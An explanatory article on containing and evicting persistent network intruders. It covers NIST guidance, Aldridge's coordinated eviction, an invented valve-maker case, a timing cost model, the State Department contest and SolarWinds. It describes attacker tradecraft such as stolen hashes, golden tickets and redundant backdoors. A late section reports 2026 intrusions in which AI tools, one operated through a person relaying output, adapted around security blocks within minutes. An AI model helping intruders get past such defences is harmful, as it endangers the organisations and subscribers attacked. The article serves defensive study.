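# Containment, eradication and recovery against persistent intruders

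## What incident response is, and what makes an intruder persistent

Incident response is the organised work of detecting a breach of computer security, limiting it, removing its cause and returning to normal operation. Most large organisations have their own staff, a contracted security firm, or both to do this work. In the United States, the standard guide is SP 800-61, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that breaks or threatens to break the law or security rules. The guide's examples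 range from a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline to tampering with a vendor's software before it reaches customers.

Most of what responders do after detecting an intrusion is containment, eradication or recovery. Containment stops the intrusion from spreading or doing more damage. Eradication removes the intruder's means of access, and recovery returns systems to normal operation. All three are harder against a person who intends to stay in the network than against a stray virus.

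### An invented intrusion

Suppose a company of two thousand people makes industrial valves, and a foreign intelligence service wants its designs. The operation would probably resemble the eight-stage model in *Targeted attack life cycle*, from Mandiant, a security firm that Google now owns. Mandiant notes that real attacks do not always follow this order.

The intruders first learn who works at the valve maker, which conferences its engineers attend and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Then they break into a small supplier and, from the supplier's real mailbox, send an engineer a price list with malicious code inside. (Jim Aldridge of Mandiant used a similar opening for an invented case in slides for the Black Hat security conference.) When the engineer opens the file, the code installs a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider operate the laptop remotely.

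The laptop is now a foothold, which is any machine, account, key or device through which the adversary can still act. Every few hours the backdoor contacts a server on the internet, fetches instructions and sends back results. Defenders call this channel command and control. The backdoor has also added itself to the list of programs that start with the computer, so it runs again whenever the laptop restarts. That entry is a persistence mechanism. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, covers anything that preserves an adversary's access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

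One laptop holds few designs, so the intruders look for passwords. Windows stores passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that an attacker can copy and try to crack. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to crack them, because other machines accept the hash itself as proof of identity. One hash on the laptop belongs to an administrator who repaired the machine last spring. The intruders use that administrator's account to move from machine to machine, which defenders call lateral movement, using the same remote-desktop and file-sharing tools as the company's staff. They reach the file server that holds the drawings. They also reach Active Directory, the Windows service that stores a company's accounts and controls who may log in where, and copy everyone's password hashes.

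From here on the intrusion involves little malware. In an early trend report, Mandiant wrote that advanced attackers often use malware to get in and then switch to legitimate users' credentials. It also argued that spending on antivirus and network monitoring often did little more than catch common worms and botnets. Mandiant had its own services to sell, but the technical point is sound, because a program that searches for malicious files won't detect an intruder who logs in with a valid password.

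Before copying the drawings, the intruders prepare in case they are discovered. They install a second, unrelated backdoor on a test-bench computer in the laboratory and have it connect to a different server. They also keep a working login for the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from home. They then copy the drawings and stay in the network, because their superiors may want something else next year.

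### What separates a persistent intruder from ordinary malware

An intruder must do more than survive a restart to count as persistent in the sense used here, since plenty of ordinary malware does that. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, may start again each time an infected computer restarts, but it mostly repeats the behaviour its author gave it, so defenders who understand one copy already understand much about the rest.

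Security specialists use "persistent" to describe the adversary behind the malicious software, often in the longer term "advanced persistent threat", or APT. NIST's glossary defines an APT as an adversary with considerable skill and resources that establishes and extends footholds in its target's systems. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defenders' efforts and is determined to maintain the level of interaction its objectives require. For anyone planning a cleanup, persistence matters more than sophistication, because an intruder with modest tools who watches and comes back causes more trouble than a highly skilled one who leaves.

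Aldridge (2012), in *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions*, similarly writes that responders should expect such adversaries to keep targeting the victim whatever countermeasures it adopts. They take steps to avoid removal, and they may study each defensive action and react to it.

Suppose antivirus software raises an alert on the engineer's laptop at the valve maker. The response team follows the older doctrine, which treated each infected system on its own. It disconnects the laptop, blocks the server that the backdoor was contacting, resets the engineer's password and rebuilds the machine. That would be good work against an automated threat. Here, the intruders lose one foothold but learn which backdoor and which server the defenders know about. They log in through the test-bench computer, stop using anything the team has seen and install something new. The team thinks it has succeeded,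 and in Aldridge's account it typically goes on thinking so until an outsider, such as the police, tells the organisation that it has intruders again. Aldridge calls this cycle "whack-a-mole".

The second backdoor's separate server is realistic. Aldridge reports that some attackers give each piece of malware its own internet addresses, so that the discovery of one family exposes none of the others. He drew on Mandiant's casework and did not count how often piecemeal cleanups failed. Aldridge also assumes a victim that is new to targeted attacks and has poor visibility into its own network. Immediate action is right when a company spots the first backdoor within hours, because it can stop the intruder before any lateral movement begins. Responders still disagree about when to act at once and when to watch first.

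In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin described adversaries who run campaigns lasting several years to target economic, proprietary or government secrets. They also judged conventional incident response insufficient against them, partly because it assumes the intrusion has already succeeded. If the adversary is going to try again, defenders can use each attempt to learn about the next.

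In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Among criminal groups, the median time between one group breaking in and a second taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Espionage groups favoured routers and VPN equipment, where the usual monitoring software does not run, and one of their backdoors, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such a backdoor, the evidence of how the intruders entered and where else they went may no longer exist.

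These numbers come from cases Mandiant investigated, which are not a random sample of breaches. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true figure for espionage is probably higher.

### The NIST life cycle, before and after 2025

The standard model of incident response has for years been a cycle of four phases, which NIST set out in Revision 2 of SP 800-61, published in August 2012. In the first phase, preparation, an organisation trains a team, collects tools and tries to prevent incidents. The second phase is detection and analysis, and the third combines containment, eradication and recovery. In the fourth, post-incident activity, the team works out what went wrong and uses the answer to prepare better.

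NIST noted that work in the third phase often returns to detection, for instance when a team removing malware checks whether other machines carry it. This smaller loop within the cycle makes up most of the response to a persistent intruder. The valve maker's team went through it only once, for one laptop.

In Revision 3, published in April 2025, Nelson and colleagues replaced the circular model with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover an organisation's ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons can be added at any point, not only at the end, to Improvement, a category within Identify.

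| Phase in Revision 2 (2012) | Functions in Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

NIST made the change because incidents had changed. When it drew the circle, Nelson and colleagues write, incidents were relatively rare, most were narrow in scope, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. A separate team could handle one, meet to review it, and then wait for the next. Now incidents are frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so a team that leaves its lessons until the end may be attacked again before it has applied them.

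That account slightly oversimplifies the past, because long recoveries and returning attackers were already familiar in 2012. NIST said that year that recovery from a large incident might take months, and advised doing it in stages, with quick, valuable fixes in the first days and weeks and changes to infrastructure later. It also observed that a resource which has suffered one successful attack often suffers another. By NIST's account, both problems have since become more common.

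Revision 3 also gives less instruction than its predecessor, because Nelson and colleagues decided that the details of response change too often, and differ too much between technologies and organisations, to set down in one fixed document. Revision 3 tells organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them, and responders still talk about the old third phase.

### Three definitions and one intrusion

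Nelson and colleagues use "containment" to mean preventing an incident from expanding. Examples include quarantining a malicious file and moving an infected machine to an isolated network. The measure may be permanent or an emergency workaround that lasts a few hours.

Their definition of eradication, "mitigating an incident's effects", is looser, but their examples are more exact. Eradication eliminates persistence mechanisms and entry points by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing every vulnerability the intruder exploited. To do this, a team has to identify all the affected machines and services, which responders call scoping.

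In recovery, staff restore systems to normal operation, confirm that they work normally and, where applicable, fix weaknesses to prevent similar incidents. They may restore clean backups, rebuild machines, install patches or change passwords. Nelson and colleagues add that if the intruder is highly sophisticated and has not revealed all its methods, staff may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system. NIST covers recovery in more detail in a separate guide, SP 800-184. Eradication and recovery can overlap, since a new password both restores an account to its owner and locks out a thief. NIST accepted in 2012 that teams sometimes eradicate while they recover. The three aims are still distinct, and the valve maker could achieve any one of them without the others.

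Suppose that on a Friday evening the team cuts the engineering network off from the internet and the rest of the company. The intruder steals no more drawings and compromises no more machines. The team has contained the intrusion, but both backdoors are still installed, the stolen passwords still work, and the engineers cannot do their jobs.

Or the team leaves everything connected for six weeks while investigators quietly list the footholds, then removes them all in one weekend. Meanwhile the intruders keep copying drawings and breaking into new machines, so the team eradicates the intrusion without having contained it. By Monday the intruders have lost access, but the engineers have no file server, because the team wiped it and needs another month to rebuild it. The intruders also still have the drawings they copied. NIST's 2012 scale for recovery effort included a "not recoverable" category,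 and its example was sensitive data that a thief had taken and published.

The last combination is the most deceptive. The team finds the laptop and the file server but never examines the test-bench computer. It restores the server from a clean backup and checks it for signs of compromise before putting it back into use, as Nelson and colleagues recommend. It also changes every password and replaces the laptop. Everything the team restored is clean and works, so managers declare the recovery complete. But the test-bench computer never stopped working, so nobody restored or checked it, and its backdoor still contacts the intruder's server. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets without the organisation's knowledge.

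The company has benefited, since its engineers are working and its customers are getting their valves. It has also put new passwords and new designs on a network that the intruders can still enter. Finding the test-bench computer would help, but the intruders would still have the supplier's mailbox, which is on a machine the company doesn't own and has no right to clean. How much is a recovery worth while the intruders still control a machine somewhere?

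## Containment, and whether to act at once or watch first

The response team at the valve maker knows about one laptop and one administrator's account, and it suspects there is more. Well before any recovery, it must decide whether to cut both off this afternoon or leave everything running and watch where the intruders go. Responders have disagreed about that choice since at least 2012, and NIST has since softened its advice.

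### Four ways to contain an intrusion

The most direct measure is to isolate a machine. Responders disconnect the engineer's laptop, or move it to a separate network where it can reach only the tools they use to examine it. The backdoor keeps running but receives no instructions. Responders can also isolate a whole segment, as the team did when it cut off the engineering network on a Friday evening. Nobody in that segment can then work normally.

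They can also disable the administrator's account. Nobody can then log in with it from any machine, including the administrator and any program that runs under it. This would achieve little at the valve maker, because the intruders have copied everyone's password hashes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advisory warns that an intruder who loses one credential will use others, create new ones or forge the tickets that Windows networks accept as proof of a login.

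Blocking a channel means setting the firewall to refuse traffic to the intruder's command-and-control server. It takes minutes and interrupts no one's work, but the backdoor stays installed. A new server is cheap, so CISA and its partners expect the intruder to switch to one. The defenders then lose track of the intruder, because they had been finding infected machines by looking for connections to the old server.

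The least common measure is to divert the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated system where responders can record their activity. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), a manual for US civilian agencies, reserves this for advanced security teams with mature capabilities. A less demanding option in the same manual is to plant fake accounts and decoy files. Employees have no reason to use them, so any use probably comes from the intruder.

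Revision 2 of SP 800-61, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, lists six criteria for choosing among such measures:

- the potential damage and theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the effect on services
- the time and resources the measure requires
- whether it contains all of the incident or only part
- how long it is supposed to last

Cutting off the engineering network scores well on limiting damage but badly on keeping services available. Blocking one server causes almost no disruption but contains only part of the intrusion. NIST gave the criteria no weights, but it advised organisations to choose a strategy for each major type of incident in advance, because the decision is much harder to make during one.

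Rebuilding a compromised computer destroys any evidence of the intrusion that exists only in its working memory. CISA's manual therefore includes a containment step for making forensic images, which are exact copies for later study.

Isolating a compromised machine can also make things worse. NIST gives the hypothetical example of a malicious program that regularly pings another machine, sending it a short message and waiting for a reply. When a responder disconnects the compromised machine, the pings fail, and the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the hard drive. NIST cites no actual case, but concludes that handlers should not assume that disconnecting a machine has prevented further damage to it. CISA and its partners warn that a human intruder who realises the victim has noticed them may also hide the evidence or set off ransomware.

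### The disagreement over timing

In 2012, NIST advised against delaying containment, calling it dangerous because an attacker could gain higher privileges or compromise more systems in the meantime. It allowed responders to monitor an attacker only in a sandbox, and only after consulting their lawyers. It also warned that an organisation that knows about a compromise and lets it continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system to attack someone else.

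Three months later, Aldridge advised nearly the opposite. Responders should put off any action that directly disrupts the intruder until they are ready for a coordinated eviction, a single short, planned operation to remove all known footholds. Until then, they should not change the passwords of compromised accounts, block command-and-control servers or rebuild infected machines. Preparation typically takes four to eight weeks.

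NIST and Aldridge conflict partly because they were writing for different readers. NIST was writing for any organisation with any kind of incident. Aldridge was writing for a company facing its first targeted intrusion, where the attacker has probably been in the network for years. The valve maker's managers would still find that both documents apply to them and give contradictory instructions.

By 2020, the five national agencies had come to largely agree with Aldridge. Their list of common mistakes includes blocking the adversary's servers and resetting passwords too early. CISA's manual for federal agencies, by contrast, makes containment a high priority but also tells defenders to avoid "tipping off" the adversary. It tells them to weigh the risk of letting the adversary stay until they know the full scope, but gives no rule for doing so.

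In their 2025 revision of the NIST guide, Nelson and colleagues advise responders to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. They changed the 2012 statement that delay "is dangerous" to say that it "can be dangerous". They also removed the sentence about liability and the ban on other kinds of monitoring, but kept the advice to consult lawyers.

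Nelson and colleagues also write that sandboxing delays containment, whereas NIST had earlier classed it as a form of containment. The newer description fits persistent intruders better, because a sandbox contains only what the intruder does inside it. If the valve maker's team diverted the intruders' session on the laptop into a sandbox, the backdoor on the test-bench computer would still be on the real network.

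### What each position assumes

Aldridge's argument depends first on the intruder noticing what defenders do. An intruder may notice that a backdoor has stopped reporting, a password has stopped working, or a piece of custom malware has turned up on a public analysis website. For this reason CISA tells agencies not to submit samples to such sites, and to telephone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. This reasoning is sound against an attentive human but irrelevant against most worms. Defenders also gain nothing by keeping quiet once the intruder knows about the investigation. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm FireEye, described such a case from August 2014 in Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). Hackers linked to the Russian government knew that Mandia's investigators were observing them inside a US agency's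 network, and they stayed anyway.

The argument for watching first also assumes that the intruder has footholds the defenders haven't found. That is a safe assumption after months of access, but usually not in the first hours. Aldridge himself says that the day after a successful eviction, the company should respond immediately to any sign of the intruder, because it is starting again from a network with no known compromised machines.

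Watching first is useful only if the defenders learn something from it, which depends on what their systems record. Aldridge says that a team given the name of an internet server should be able to find out within an hour which of its machines looked it up, and that a team given a username should be able to list within a day every system that account logged into. A company that meets these targets can trace the administrator's account from the laptop to the file server and perhaps to the test bench. Without such records, a company will spend its first weeks installing logging while the intruders go on working unobserved. Aldridge's advice is meant for victims with poor visibility, so it will often apply to companies that lack these records.

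Finally, the company has to be able to bear what it loses while it waits. Aldridge makes an exception for a financial firm losing cash to criminals almost as fast as it can count the losses. That firm should contain the attack at once and accept that the criminals will know they have been detected. Even an incomplete response forces them to divert effort from the theft. Aldridge would also allow early, limited containment when an intruder is almost certainly about to steal something whose loss would do severe damage.

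That exception allows a middle course. The valve maker could take its unreleased designs off the file server and leave the laptop alone. For cases where the intruder must not be alerted, CISA and its partners similarly suggest reducing the privileges of the affected accounts without revoking them. An intruder who suddenly can't open a folder may still realize they have been detected, but a permissions change has more innocent explanations than a backdoor that stops working.

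NIST's 2012 position also rests on assumptions. Its concern that intruders will gain higher privileges matters less at the valve maker, where they already have everyone's password hashes. Its concern about other systems is stronger, particularly when those systems belong to someone else. The valve maker's customers trust email from its engineers, and they have not agreed to bear any risk so that the company can investigate at its own pace. On liability, NIST wrote only that an organisation "may" be liable and cited no statute or judgment, and the law will differ between countries. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) tells organisations to seek legal advice before they let an intrusion continue to collect evidence. Possible liability is a good reason to call a lawyer on the first day, but it can't determine in general when to act.

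### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how these assumptions interact. If the intruders do the same amount of damage each day they have access, the company can measure its losses in days of access.

If the team acts today, it removes every foothold with probability q0. If it misses one, the intruders keep hidden access for H more days. The expected loss is therefore (1 − q0)H days. If the team waits, it loses T days for certain while it investigates, and then removes everything with a higher probability, q1. Its expected loss is T + (1 − q1)H. Waiting is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

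(q1 − q0)H > T

Let T be 42 days, the middle of Aldridge's range of four to eight weeks. Suppose immediate action has a 20% chance of removing everything and a prepared eviction has an 80% chance.

| If removal is incomplete, hidden access lasts | Expected loss if the team acts now | Expected loss if the team waits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 160 days | 82 days |
| 30 days | 24 days | 48 days |

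Waiting halves the loss in one case and doubles it in the other. It breaks even at 70 days of hidden access. Mandiant's median times to detection in 2025 were 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all intrusions. If an intruder who survives a cleanup stays hidden for about as long as a new one, the valve maker should wait, but a typical victim of crime should not.

The two probabilities are invented. Aldridge reports that the prepared approach has worked in the field but gives no success rates for either method, so a team has to guess at the numbers that matter most. The values can also change during preparation. If the company improves its monitoring, it will find a missed foothold sooner, which makes H smaller. If the intruder spreads during the investigation or notices it, q1 gets smaller. If q1 were only 0.4, waiting would not be worthwhile even at 200 days.

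Constant losses are the least realistic part of the example. Suppose the intruders have just found the new designs and are copying them, so that each of the next ten days causes as much loss as ten ordinary days. Six weeks of waiting then causes as much loss as 132 ordinary days instead of 42. Whether the team should act at once depends on whether an incomplete response would interrupt the copying. If it would, and only ordinary losses followed, the break-even point rises from 70 hidden days to 220, and the team should act at once even when H is 200. If the intruders would carry on through the test-bench computer, the break-even point rises only to 100 days, and waiting is still better when H is 200. Aldridge's exception for stolen cash rests on the same reasoning, since even a clumsy response hinders the thieves. If the intruders finished copying the designs before anyone noticed them, neither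 choice gets the designs back, and the decision affects only what they might take next.

The formula counts only the company's own losses. Harm to customers would have to go in separately, and it would usually favour acting sooner.

### The contest in the State Department's network

The best-known public account of an intruder who fought removal comes from Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). At an Aspen Institute event in March 2017, Ledgett described how hackers from an unnamed country had broken into an unclassified US government system. Defense One reported that the defenders kept removing the channel the hackers used to control their malware, and the hackers kept introducing new ones. This went on for about 24 hours, and Ledgett called it "basically hand-to-hand combat within a network". The NSA eventually expelled the hackers.

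Ledgett placed the contest in late 2015, but the NSA later confirmed that it took place in 2014 and declined to discuss anything else, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017). Current and former officials told the *Washington Post* that the victim was the State Department and that the hackers worked for a Russian spy agency. The Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat* summarises their account. The department shut down its unclassified email for a weekend, supposedly for maintenance. One former official called that a cover story, meant to keep the Russians from learning that the government was about to remove them. A Western intelligence service had also broken into the hackers' computers and the surveillance cameras in their workspace, and alerted the NSA to the intrusion.

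The episode supports Aldridge's claim that an intruder may respond to each defensive action, and shows that the response can come within hours. Cutting one channel achieved very little. The maintenance cover story also follows Aldridge's advice to conceal the preparations and then remove everything at once. Despite the concealment, the defenders still had to win a fight while the intruders were watching.

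They had help from the NSA, which was spying on the attackers and could see them preparing their next moves. Few victims can expect such help. Without it, the valve maker's team would learn of a new channel only after the intruders had begun to use it, if at all.

Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017), citing the *Post*, reports that the Russians were looking for a confrontation to test how far the United States would escalate, and secrecy has little value against an intruder who wants the defenders to notice.

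### When the intruder moves in minutes

Ledgett's opponents had to work hard for a day to keep replacing what they lost. Two reports from late 2026 describe intruders who used AI to find a way around obstacles within minutes.

Maniath and Jasmin's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The attackers entered through a custom web application. They were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). Within 13 minutes they had placed web shells (small scripts that run any command an outsider sends) on three neighbouring servers. When the compromised machines could not connect directly to the attackers'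 server, the attackers found a neighbour with different network access and built a relay through it, again within minutes. Several of these tasks ran at the same time.

The techniques were mostly familiar, but Microsoft drew attention to how the operation responded to failure. After a failed attempt, it changed the account, port, tool or route and tried again. The attackers' server hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform built for authorised security testing. Microsoft concluded that someone was running their own copy of it, but could not tell which actions were the AI's and which were the operator's. The person or group controlling the server replaced the console with a different tool over the following weeks, and what else they did is unknown. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft did not call the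 attack fully autonomous, and it saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator and two universities.

Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) shows the human part more clearly. On 22 September 2026, someone was typing commands by hand on the retailer's web server, with spelling mistakes such as "pwoershell". Security software blocked every malicious program the attackers tried, including one they ran five times in about 20 minutes. The next day, the server received around 50 long scripts in two hours, with no typing errors. Some contained comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and corrected a previous conclusion. About ten minutes after first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, the attackers had taken a shared secret from one of its components and used it to run commands on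 a second server.

Symantec judged with high confidence that an AI had written the scripts, and with moderate confidence that a person was relaying them. Commands came at least seven seconds apart, and the attackers paused for two to eight minutes before each change of strategy. That timing would fit someone copying the server's output into an AI tool and pasting the next script back. Symantec saw no data theft or encryption, although the attackers stole credentials for the company's Windows network. It found similar scripts on three of the retailer's database servers from 18 September, so the attackers had probably used AI before the day of clumsy typing.

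At the retailer, the automatic blocks worked as designed and gave the defenders about a day. Nobody used that time to isolate the web server, and it was evidently still reachable when the attackers came back, having learned from the blocks which programs would fail. Aldridge's warning about piecemeal blocking fits the case well, but six weeks of quiet observation would hardly have helped. Isolating the web server on 22 September would have denied the attackers the machine from which they reached the second server, though perhaps not the one from which they reached the database servers.

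An intruder's speed has mixed effects on the worked example. A faster intruder causes losses sooner, which favours acting at once. It can also add footholds faster than investigators can list them, which lowers the chance that a prepared eviction will find them all (q1). But it recovers more easily from a partial cleanup too, so the chance of success from acting immediately (q0) also falls. If q0 dropped from 0.2 to zero and q1 from 0.8 to 0.4, waiting would still be better at 200 hidden days, since the expected gain would be 0.4 × 200 = 80 days, against a wait of 42. It is therefore still better to watch a long-established spy first, provided that the spy isn't about to take something irreplaceable. A faster investigation would strengthen the case for watching. With the original probabilities, an investigation of two weeks would lower the break-even point from 70 days to about 23.

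The choice is much simpler for a new intrusion, because no team can meet, weigh six criteria and consult a lawyer in 13 minutes. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring security software to take some containment steps automatically, such as isolating a compromised machine, while letting staff choose other measures manually. That would suit the service provider's case, at least for the first server.

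In older intrusions, however, automatic isolation warns the intruders that they have been found. A rule that disconnects any machine with a known backdoor will disconnect the engineer's laptop as soon as the software recognises the malware, before the team has met. A company that wants to watch the intruders has to exempt the machines it is studying, and on those machines it loses the only response fast enough for an intruder like the one at the service provider.

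## Eradication as finding and removing every foothold

Suppose the valve maker's team decides to watch the intruders first. Six weeks later it has to remove them, and the managers want to know how they will tell whether the removal worked. The answer depends on what they mean by eradication, since people use the word for three standards.

The loosest standard for eradication is that the team has removed every foothold on its list of known ones, such as the laptop, the file server and the administrator's account. A stricter standard is that no foothold remains, including those the team doesn't know about, such as the test-bench computer and the VPN login. This is harder to confirm because the team has no complete list to check against. The strictest standard also requires the team to close the ways in, so that the intruders can't repeat what they did before.

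Nelson and colleagues give the strictest definition because theirs covers entry points as well as persistence mechanisms. They limit the task to hosts and services within the organisation, which excludes the supplier's mailbox, though the valve maker can still screen the supplier's attachments more carefully. A team that reports an intruder eradicated can usually show only that it has removed the footholds it knew about.

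### Scoping

Before it can remove anything, the team has to find out which machines, accounts and data the intruders have reached. Aldridge lists what investigators should establish:

- whether the attack is still going on
- how and when the intruders first got in
- which systems and accounts they affected
- which tools and servers they use
- what information they may have taken

The team follows each link it finds to the next. It first checks its records for other machines that contacted the server used by the laptop's backdoor. It finds none, because the test-bench backdoor uses a different server. The team then lists every machine that the administrator's account logged into. The list includes the file server, the Active Directory server and, if the logs go back far enough, the test bench, where the intruders used that account to install their second backdoor. On the test bench, the team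 finds an unfamiliar program and a new server address, and it searches the whole network for both. It stops when a round of searching finds nothing new, which means only that the records contain no further links to follow.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) advises responders to treat every credential found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system the associated accounts later accessed as compromised. The valve maker's administrator repairs computers all over the company, so legitimate logins alone would lead responders to treat hundreds of machines as compromised.

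Aldridge divides compromised systems into "infected" and "accessed" ones, which can reduce the number that responders need to rebuild. An infected system is one on which the attacker installed something, such as a backdoor or a program that records network traffic. An accessed system is one that the attacker used, for instance to copy files or extract passwords, without leaving any sign of installed tools. Responders should generally rebuild infected systems, but may not need to rebuild accessed ones. CISA makes much the same distinction between machines that the intruder altered and machines where it only read data.

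The valve maker's Active Directory server is merely accessed by Aldridge's definition, although the intruders took everyone's password hashes from it. Rebuilding the server would not undo the theft, so the company has to change every password. A server may also be classed as accessed only because evidence of an installation is missing. If its logs cover just the past 90 days, for example, they would no longer show an installation in the spring. It would be prudent to rebuild any important machine with poor logs as if it were infected.

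### A coordinated eviction, step by step

Aldridge divides the removal into three phases: posturing, the remediation event and strategic changes. Posturing is four to eight weeks of quiet preparation alongside the investigation. During this phase, the company appoints someone to lead the removal, wins its executives' support and postpones other IT projects. CISA adds that staff should discuss the plan only over channels the intruders can't read, which rules out the company's own email.

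The hardest job in this phase is usually preparing to change every password. Programs use many of the accounts to log in to other programs. The password for the valve maker's ordering system may be stored in a script that nobody has opened for years, and if the team changes the password without updating the script, orders stop. So the team has to list these service accounts and find out what depends on each. It also has to plan for salespeople who are travelling when the passwords change. Aldridge recommends giving the password change its own project leader.

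The team also prepares defences that make it harder for the intruder to return, such as firewall rules that stop workstations from connecting directly to each other, a second proof of identity for remote logins, and software that lets only approved programs run on the most important servers. Aldridge warns against using the crisis to fix everything. For example, an hour spent discussing which version of a login protocol to allow is wasted if every workstation has the same local administrator password.

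The event itself usually takes 24 to 48 hours over a weekend. Aldridge reports that the most successful organisations worked in roughly this order:

1. Disconnect the whole network from the internet.
2. Block the intruders' known servers, along with dynamic DNS providers, whose services let an intruder quickly point a domain name at a new address.
3. Reset every password.
4. Rebuild or replace the compromised machines.
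5. Switch on the defences prepared in advance.
6. Check that each of these steps has worked.
7. Reconnect to the internet and test that the business can operate.

Disconnecting first stops the intruders from controlling their backdoors, even though the backdoors keep running. It also stops them from seeing the passwords change or installing replacement backdoors, as the State Department's intruders did for 24 hours. The checking matters because dozens of people may be making changes at once, and one forgotten server can undo the weekend's work. In a large company, Aldridge allows a series of smaller events instead.

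The order of steps 3 and 4 is open to question. Aldridge's conference slides, *Targeted Intrusion Remediation*, put replacing the compromised machines before resetting passwords, and CISA's guidance also puts the general password reset after the rebuilding. That order seems safer. If an engineer types a new password on a machine that still has a keylogger, the keylogger can store it. If the team then overlooks that machine, the intruders can collect the password once the network reconnects.

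Strategic changes are too large to make during the preparation or the weekend. Aldridge suggests hiring people to hunt for intruders full time, dividing up networks in which any machine can reach any other, and keeping administrators' passwords in a vault that changes each one after use. Such a vault would have made the hash that an administrator left on the engineer's laptop last spring useless within the day. Smart cards might not have helped because, as Aldridge points out, Active Directory keeps a password hash even for accounts that require a card, and an attacker can steal and use that hash.

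### Why a stolen directory forces a reset of everything

An intruder who controls Active Directory has privileged access to every system and user it manages, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024). Changing only the passwords of accounts that the intruders are known to have used would therefore leave them thousands of others. Aldridge argues that changing every password also helps if the investigation missed a backdoor, because the backdoor is less useful to an intruder when none of the stolen passwords work.

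Changing the passwords of people and programs is still not enough, because an intruder can also steal the keys that the network uses to verify their identities. When an engineer logs in to a Windows network, an Active Directory server issues a ticket that stands in for the password for the next few hours. The server protects each ticket with a key derived from the password of krbtgt, an account that no person uses. Anyone who has this key can forge a ticket for any user, including an administrator, without knowing that user's password. Security specialists call the forgery a golden ticket, and it still works after the user changes their password.

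The valve maker's intruders copied every hash in Active Directory, including the one for krbtgt. CISA tells responders to reset that account's password twice, and to start the second reset only when the first has finished. Active Directory keeps the previous krbtgt password as well as the current one and accepts tickets made with either, so the stolen key works until the second reset removes it. On a large network, each reset can take a long time to reach every server.

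Companies that use cloud services may have another key to replace. Many companies let staff use one login for both their own network and services such as Microsoft 365. A company server signs a statement that the user has logged in, and the cloud service trusts the signature. An intruder who steals the signing key can forge these statements for any user and claim that the user also passed multi-factor authentication. Changing passwords doesn't stop this either, so the company has to replace the signing certificate.

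CISA's advice to "Rotate all the Secrets" covers ordinary and administrative accounts, service accounts, the values that generate one-time login codes, and the keys that protect routers and other network equipment. Computers also have their own Active Directory passwords, which they normally change every 30 days. CISA advises cutting that interval to two or three days during the eviction. If an intruder has gained administrator-level credentials or abused the signing of logins, CISA tells organisations to treat everything that relies on the same identity system as compromised. If that system is totally compromised, they have to rebuild it in full, and CISA says rebuilding the whole environment is often the safest course against an adversary this capable.

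### CISA's guidance for SolarWinds victims

CISA wrote its guidance for a particular intruder. In 2020, network defenders discovered that someone had added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The intruders followed up in only some of the networks that installed the code. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a one-page brief for executives, warned that the intruders had created backdoors in those networks so that they could return.

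The guidance followed in May 2021, for federal agencies with evidence of such follow-up activity. Its three phases match Aldridge's closely.

| | Aldridge | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Posturing, typically four to eight weeks | Pre-eviction: scope the intrusion and harden the network |
| Removal | Remediation event, typically 24 to 48 hours | Eviction: eleven steps, with the network offline for three to five days |
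| After | Strategic changes | Post-eviction: report remaining risk, reconnect, watch closely, and spend 60 days tightening control of administrators' accounts |

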